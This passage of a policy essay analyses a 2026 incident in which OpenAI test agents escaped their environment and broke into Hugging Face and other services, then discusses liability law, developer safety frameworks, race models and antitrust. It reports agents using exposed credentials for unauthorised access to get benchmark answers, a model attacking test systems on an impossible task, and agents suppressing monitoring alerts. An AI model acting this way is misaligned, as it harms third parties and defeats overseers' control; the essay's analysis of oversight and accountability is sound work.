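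On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used two of the accounts to help carry out the attack and only read data in the other two. In August OpenAI added that the agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, caught a model trying to break into the institute's own test systems to find answers to an impossible task (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*).

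By October the list included government websites, according to *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* (McCabe). OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating many more cases, and *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents, a figure that covers far more than break-ins. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's had become public, so a developer's silence before July is poor evidence that its tests were harmless.

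### Who could have prevented it

OpenAI chose the models, the safeguards, the test environment and how closely to monitor the test. It also gained the most, because it learned what its models could do and which safeguards a product would need. The public may benefit from safer products, but Hugging Face stood to benefit no more than anyone else.

Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, while its staff worked around the clock. The company has not published a total cost. OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, worth between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts quoted by Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. Some of that cost may have come out of OpenAI's existing research budget.

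Hugging Face could have done more to protect itself. The agents got in through two weaknesses in how it processed uploaded datasets, and it has since fixed both. It has also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, such as giving each program only the access it needs and using credentials that expire quickly. Hugging Face has good reason to take these precautions anyway, because they also keep out criminals.

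But those precautions would have protected only Hugging Face. The agents tried several services, and better supervision at OpenAI would have covered all of them, including companies that did not know the test was happening, so OpenAI was almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider for this risk.

If OpenAI expected to pay for only part of the harm to other companies, it had too little reason to pay for that supervision. Moral hazard may therefore explain part of what happened, but not all of it. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, so OpenAI had strong reasons to contain them for its own sake. As at Boeing, warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. The staff who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May.

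### Why Hugging Face may have to bear its own loss

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise at work, OpenAI would have had to pay. American law holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and trained them carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not extend to AI agents, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person or an employee. An AI system has no legal duty of care, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its owner would be liable.

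Computer-crime law fits no better. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, says a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in, and Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program carries out a break-in. Britain may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently.

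That leaves negligence, which would require Hugging Face to show what a reasonably careful developer does when testing a model for hacking ability, and that OpenAI did less. Developers have little settled practice to compare against, and OpenAI holds most of the records. Weil points out that this case is otherwise unusually easy, because OpenAI has identified itself, publicly described its reduced safeguards and can afford to pay. Most victims of a future incident would have fewer of these advantages.

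OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. It also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to tell them about those warnings and instructions.

A court would also ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that the paper introducing ExploitGym had already described models going beyond the weakness they were told to use. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 answers, but 90 did not count because it had used a different weakness. This is weak evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since finding another way into the test software is much less alarming than attacking a third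 party. OpenAI's own warnings are stronger evidence, because they showed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Each new incident will make it harder for a developer to call the next one unforeseeable.

In 2025 California passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But a claimant alleging negligence would presumably still have to prove that people at the company were careless.

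Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If a victim does not seek damages, the developer pays none, though it may still lose customers and its reputation.

### Whether the test was reasonable

OpenAI had a serious reason for reducing the safeguards. A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Testing a less restricted version gives the developer a better idea of the worst the model could do and so of what protections it needs. If developers stopped such tests, they might release dangerous models without realising it.

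Weil wants the law to hold developers strictly liable, but thinks it is not clear that reducing the safeguards was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew. OpenAI had trained the models to follow rules against this kind of conduct and had put them in an isolated environment. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws.

This is a good reason to test a model that will not refuse, but a weaker excuse for not monitoring it. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That version may have benefited from hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. But monitoring need not interfere with measuring what a model can do, and Delangue called it "101" for anyone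 running agents.

OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The case for using these during the test is less clear than the case for monitoring, because they might have made the results less informative. The decision to carry on after the June alert is also hard to defend, although the staff on duty may not have known about the earlier signs.

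### Payments, lawsuits and investigations

In late July Delangue asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). In its July and August statements, OpenAI mentions no payment but says it helped with Hugging Face's investigation and added the company to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

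Other parties did go to court. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest group, sued OpenAI in California, saying that the incident had diverted the group's staff and money. It tries to get around the problem of intent by arguing that people at OpenAI either knew about the unauthorised access or were wilfully blind to it. The June alert gives this argument some support, but staff who look at a warning and misjudge it seem careless rather than wilfully blind. OpenAI calls the suit "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

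Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Alabama and 14 other states had also asked the company to keep its records and halt such tests, according to SC Media's *Alabama attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over AI breach*. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. The complaint cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the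 software library RubyGems and Australian government websites. No court has tested these claims, and many of the more than 80 incidents may not have been successful attacks.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the total would be $400,000, much less than the cost of OpenAI's investigation. But the court could count violations differently. California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

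### Changes to testing

By late August OpenAI had paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold while it tightened security. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the activity. These changes directly address the failures of June and July, and OpenAI made them before any court had ordered it to act.

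They did not work perfectly. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. The escape may not have counted as one of the most serious alerts, but a faster alarm does little good if agents can keep running while people decide what to do.

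On the day California sued it, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The model mainly responsible for the July attack was never meant for release, so monitoring limited to models planned for release could miss a similar attack.

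## AI developers' voluntary safety rules under competition

OpenAI tightened its testing after the Hugging Face break-in without a court order. But the break-in had just embarrassed the company publicly, so its response is limited evidence of what developers do when a precaution is expensive, no law requires it and a rival is a few months behind. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated this kind of competition among the most severe AI risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published their own safety rules, which all allow for the possibility that rivals will take less care.

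### What the companies promise

The three frameworks work in much the same way. Each company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. It promises stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the document doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Managers can therefore say they have complied whether they are 60% or 99% sure.

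OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If the rival has almost none, this last condition requires very little. Most of the protection then comes from the condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

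In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It reasons that some protections do little for society unless everyone applies them. For example, protecting one model from theft achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another company.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the plans the company expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would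 set the pace. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's policy includes promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will match their precautions.

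A race is most likely to produce a situation in which a close rival has weak safeguards. For that case, Anthropic has promised to publish a report that compares it with its competitors and explains why going ahead is justified. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of the board must approve the report. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing, but it does not promise to pause.

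### When a careless rival can take business

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

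Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the second team would give up all its safety to win. The leader can then keep a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the second team would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win by taking greater risks, so the leader can keep a level of 0.4. In general, the highest safety level the leader can keep and still win is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

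A race to develop AI can become more dangerous when more teams join. It can also become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that it could win by cutting safety. The finding about capabilities does not imply that teams should hide their safety precautions.

In this race, every team loses everything if there is a disaster. The teams still cut safety because they are afraid of losing the race, so this is a model of competition more than of moral hazard. Unlike these teams, real AI companies share the market, and a developer may pay for very little of the harm when a fraudster uses its AI model.

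A simpler example includes both problems. Two developers sell similar models, and taking care costs each of them $3 billion. A careless developer releases better models sooner and so takes $5 billion in business from a careful rival. Each careless developer also causes $10 billion in expected harm, mostly to other people, and bears a share s of it.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
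| Developer is careful | Pays 3 for care | Pays 3 for care and loses 5 in business |
| Developer is careless | Gains 5 in business and pays 10s for harm | Pays 10s for harm |

Whatever its rival does, a developer is better off by 8 if it is careless, before it pays for any harm. It saves 3 on care and either gains 5 in business or avoids losing 5. It will therefore take care voluntarily only if it would otherwise pay for more than 8 of the 10 in harm, a share above 0.8.

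But if both developers are careless, neither takes business from the other, so each saves only 3 and pays 10s. When s is above 0.3, both would be better off if both took care. Between 0.3 and 0.8, they want an agreement to take care, but neither will do so alone. Below 0.3, both prefer that neither takes care, although this causes 20 of harm that they could prevent for 6.

The remedy depends on the share of the harm that each developer bears. Below 0.3, moral hazard alone makes both developers careless, and talks between them will not help. Between 0.3 and 0.8, each would take care if it had no rival, but competition stops it from doing so. A developer in that range can sincerely ask for rules that it does not follow on its own. But a developer below 0.3 might ask for the same rules because it expects good publicity and no legislation.

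Someone would also need to check that developers were keeping any agreement. At a borne share of 0.5, a developer that secretly broke it would gain 8 and lose 5, leaving it 3 better off until someone noticed.

Rivals may also stand to gain different amounts from being careless. If a developer that had fallen behind could win 9 in business by being careless, it would gain 12 in total, so it would be careless even if it paid for all 10 of the harm. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar case in a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. According to that account, the sprint ends when the player behind comes to believe that it would lose more in a catastrophe, but cutting off its supply of chips does not end the sprint.

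### Rules kept and rules loosened

OpenAI has followed its framework when doing so delayed its work and required more computing. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical hacking ability. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as the framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company planned to release, and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

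On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

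OpenAI's delay is the best evidence that a developer will restrain itself, because the company gave up sales of a product it had planned to release within weeks. But state attorneys general were already investigating the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI probably expected another failure to have worse consequences for it than usual. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

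Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

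Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. But it also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to sell shares, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, though outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic lost by it. The company kept releasing new products that autumn.

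Both companies have also loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the earlier version had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to stop, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came mainly from other sources. That may be right, but a standard does not bind a company tightly if the company can narrow it shortly before having to meet it.

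The largest change was Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the rewrite left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as a good argument. This criticism of the release rules is fair, but the company has since strengthened outside review. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to order an external review of the company's risk reports, and must approve the reviewers.

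OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, as its models approach or reach the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may be stricter, because the company has promised more monitoring and earlier safeguards.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's own rules call for stronger precautions when the speed-up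 from AI reaches a threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, though it said it was relying on its expectations for future models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, also keeps its reports confidential, but an insurer uses its grades to set premiums. A poor review from METR does not automatically cost a developer money.

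### What else could make a developer careful

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

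In the two-developer example, a careful developer with a good reputation loses less business. If a careless rival could take only 1 in business instead of 5, each developer would take care as long as it paid for more than 40% of the harm. If being careful won at least 3 in business from a careless rival, each would take care even if it paid for none of the harm.

Amodei's evidence is his account of his own company, but one recent case partly supports it. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, but their access depends on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.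 One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's example seems to have led to both Altman's promise and OpenAI's weaker version of the practice. Reputational pressure works best on precautions that recruits and reporters can see, and much of what happens during training is not visible to them.

Customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A company that buys an AI agent will want to know whether the agent could leak its files, but the company has much less reason to pay for precautions that protect outsiders such as Hugging Face. Investors may tolerate caution more than developers fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning after news of its training delay, according to Tech Trenches, although index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

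Staff can see precautions that customers and investors cannot. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so threatening to leave gives them some influence. But many employees own shares that gain value when their company leads, and the signatories asked the government to act but demanded nothing of their employers. At Boeing, a senior manager who warned the whole board about production pressure said he never received a reply.

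The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a large enough catastrophe, which gives them a motive to prevent one. OpenAI called racing at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). This motive is strongest for disasters that would spare nobody. It does very little to prevent fraud, or to stop a chatbot from harming a teenager, because those harms don't endanger the company's managers.

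Fear of a rival's mistakes does not by itself make a developer careful, even when those mistakes could be catastrophic. Suppose that each developer in the example bears only 2 of the harm from its own carelessness, plus another 2 from its rival's. If both are careless, each now loses 4, while care costs each of them 3, so both want an agreement. Yet a developer acting alone still gains 8 by being careless and bears only 2 more in harm.

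A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may regard staying ahead as a precaution. Anthropic's policy relies partly on this reasoning when it warns that careful developers would lose their influence if they stopped. The argument could be correct, but it also favours the company's commercial interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race.

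### Why an agreement to slow down meets antitrust law

Developers who will not be careful alone may still want an agreement to be careful together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay better models looks a lot like a limit on output.

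Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In the two-developer example, companies with a borne share below 0.3 would welcome that kind of agreement, because each would prefer that both be careless. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. AI developers who argued that competition itself was the danger would have to overcome that ruling.

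On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly. He asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

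Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself establish an agreement, and a leader who praises an essay has not promised a rival to delay a product. Still, even a lawsuit the companies win can make their lawyers reluctant to approve the next meeting. An article on Lawfare, a legal website, argues that antitrust uncertainty, real or perceived, discourages cooperation on safety.

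Altman was right about part of the work. Anthropic did not need permission to delay its own training, and companies that share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour are unlikely to be limiting output. The legal problem is greatest for a joint pause, because each company's promise depends on the others'.

Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Critics of Amodei's plan fear it would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that wealthy incumbents could afford the new requirements but smaller competitors could not. This is a serious objection to a broad exemption, because companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could easily start discussing prices or release dates.

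Another Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies about those two agencies, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, who can claim triple damages. A 1984 law gives joint research some protection from such suits. It requires courts to use the rule of reason and, if the companies register the project, limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. The law would probably suit shared safety research better than an agreement to stop training.

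Even a lawful agreement would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference if they had enough access.

A law requiring the same precautions of every American developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying the same statute is not an agreement between companies. Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to slow development, since it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. But such a law would not bind Chinese developers, and President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

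## Laws and insurance that would make AI developers bear more of the harm

A law can bind developers that would not take care voluntarily. It can raise the share of the harm they expect to pay for, or require particular precautions regardless of that share. American states have mostly taken the milder approach of making developers disclose the precautions they take.

### Safety laws in California and New York

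California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

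The largest penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act closely tracks that law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the act's penalties in March 2026. A federal bill drafted in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The table compares these maximum penalties with a $1 billion loss, the threshold for catastrophic property damage in California's law and the federal draft.

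| Law | Maximum penalty for one violation | Share of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.1% |
| New York, as first signed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | 1% to 3% |
| New York, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Federal draft, if the violation lasts a year | $365 million | 36.5% |

Even if a developer committed several violations at once, the state penalties would add almost nothing to the share of the harm it bears. The penalties are also for failing to publish, report or follow the framework, rather than for the harm itself, and none of the money compensates victims.

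SB 53 does more to reveal how much care developers take. A materially false statement about how a developer follows its framework is now a violation, and the law protects safety staff who report dangers. But the developer writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a violation by promising little. It can also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. In a negligence case, by contrast, the court decides what reasonable care required.

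Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Associated Press's account of California's lawsuit mentions that OpenAI discovered in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts, which looks closer to that definition.

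SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so insurers and victims cannot read them. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much the state still relies on older laws. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which California could have brought without SB 53.

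New York may eventually require more of AI developers. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The power to write rules could matter more than the size of the fines.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect causes death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm, the manufacturer must pay even if it was careful. It must also pay for damage to property or data that people do not use for work. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

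The directive also addresses hidden care by letting a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is probable. These rules would be very useful to a family in the Raines' position.

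Hugging Face could not claim, because only individuals can. In most countries, a manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers will surely try this defence, since they often cannot predict what a model will do.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and companies whose claims depend on proving fault. If a claimant showed that a developer or deployer had been careless, the court could have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's own rules.

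### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American law holds people strictly liable for harm from activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for damage from flying debris even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil and Porcaro both want to extend this doctrine to advanced AI.

Weil thinks the Hugging Face break-in supports the case for strict liability, because the agents escaped despite precautions that were not obviously careless. Better monitoring would probably have caught them, but under strict liability Hugging Face would not have to prove what counts as good monitoring.

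The law could also make developers pay by treating an AI system as its developer's employee, but this would leave some harms uncovered. As Weil points out, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly, but not for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a developer would be liable for a model that hacked a company to finish its task, but probably not for one pursuing a goal it had picked up in training. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would avoid this problem by making the developer pay if an AI system does something for which a human would be liable and no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent.

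Porcaro would instead make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole loss from either. This would help somebody who lost money to a scam run on an open-weight model in an American data centre, even if the model's developer was abroad. The host can cut off a suspicious customer but may be unable to retrain the model. If a criminal runs the model on his own computer, there is no host to hold liable. Porcaro also acknowledges a legal obstacle, which is that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or physical damage, whereas many AI incidents involve stolen data or lost money.

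The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, has drafted a narrower bill for legislatures to copy. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable once the total harm over any 12 months reached 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or included a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

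These thresholds spare developers strict liability for everyday errors, but they also exclude an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill has the most effect on accidents that are large but that the developer can still pay for. A developer with $50 billion to lose would face the full cost of a $5 billion accident, but only a twentieth of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

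Weil accepts that ordinary damages stop deterring a developer once the harm exceeds what it could pay. He proposes charging the developer earlier, by having courts add punitive damages when it causes a small accident that could have been much worse. These damages would be proportional to the uninsurable risk it took.

Suppose that careless testing gives a developer a 10% chance each year of a break-in that does $10 million of harm, and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The developer can pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $1.001 billion a year, nearly all of it from the catastrophe. But the developer expects to pay only $51 million a year, $1 million for break-ins and $50 million for the catastrophe, so it will not spend $500 million a year on precautions that would remove both dangers.

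To correct this, the court has to charge for the $950 billion that the developer could never pay after a catastrophe. The punitive award for each break-in should be

(chance of catastrophe × unpayable harm) ÷ chance of a break-in

which is 0.001 × $950 billion ÷ 0.1, or $9.5 billion. The developer now expects to pay $1.001 billion a year, the same as the harm it risks, so it buys the precautions. It can also afford a $9.5 billion award, unlike a $1 trillion one.

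The calculation is simple, but a court would struggle to estimate the numbers in it. If the catastrophe were ten times less likely, the right award would be $950 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about the likelihood by more than a factor of ten. Weil himself says the danger at Hugging Face may have been small because the agents were pursuing only the benchmark answers, although he adds that no other safeguard worked.

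American law would also need to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 950 times the compensation. A claimant could argue that the court should count the harm that nearly happened, which the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed. But an award this large would be hard to justify that way.

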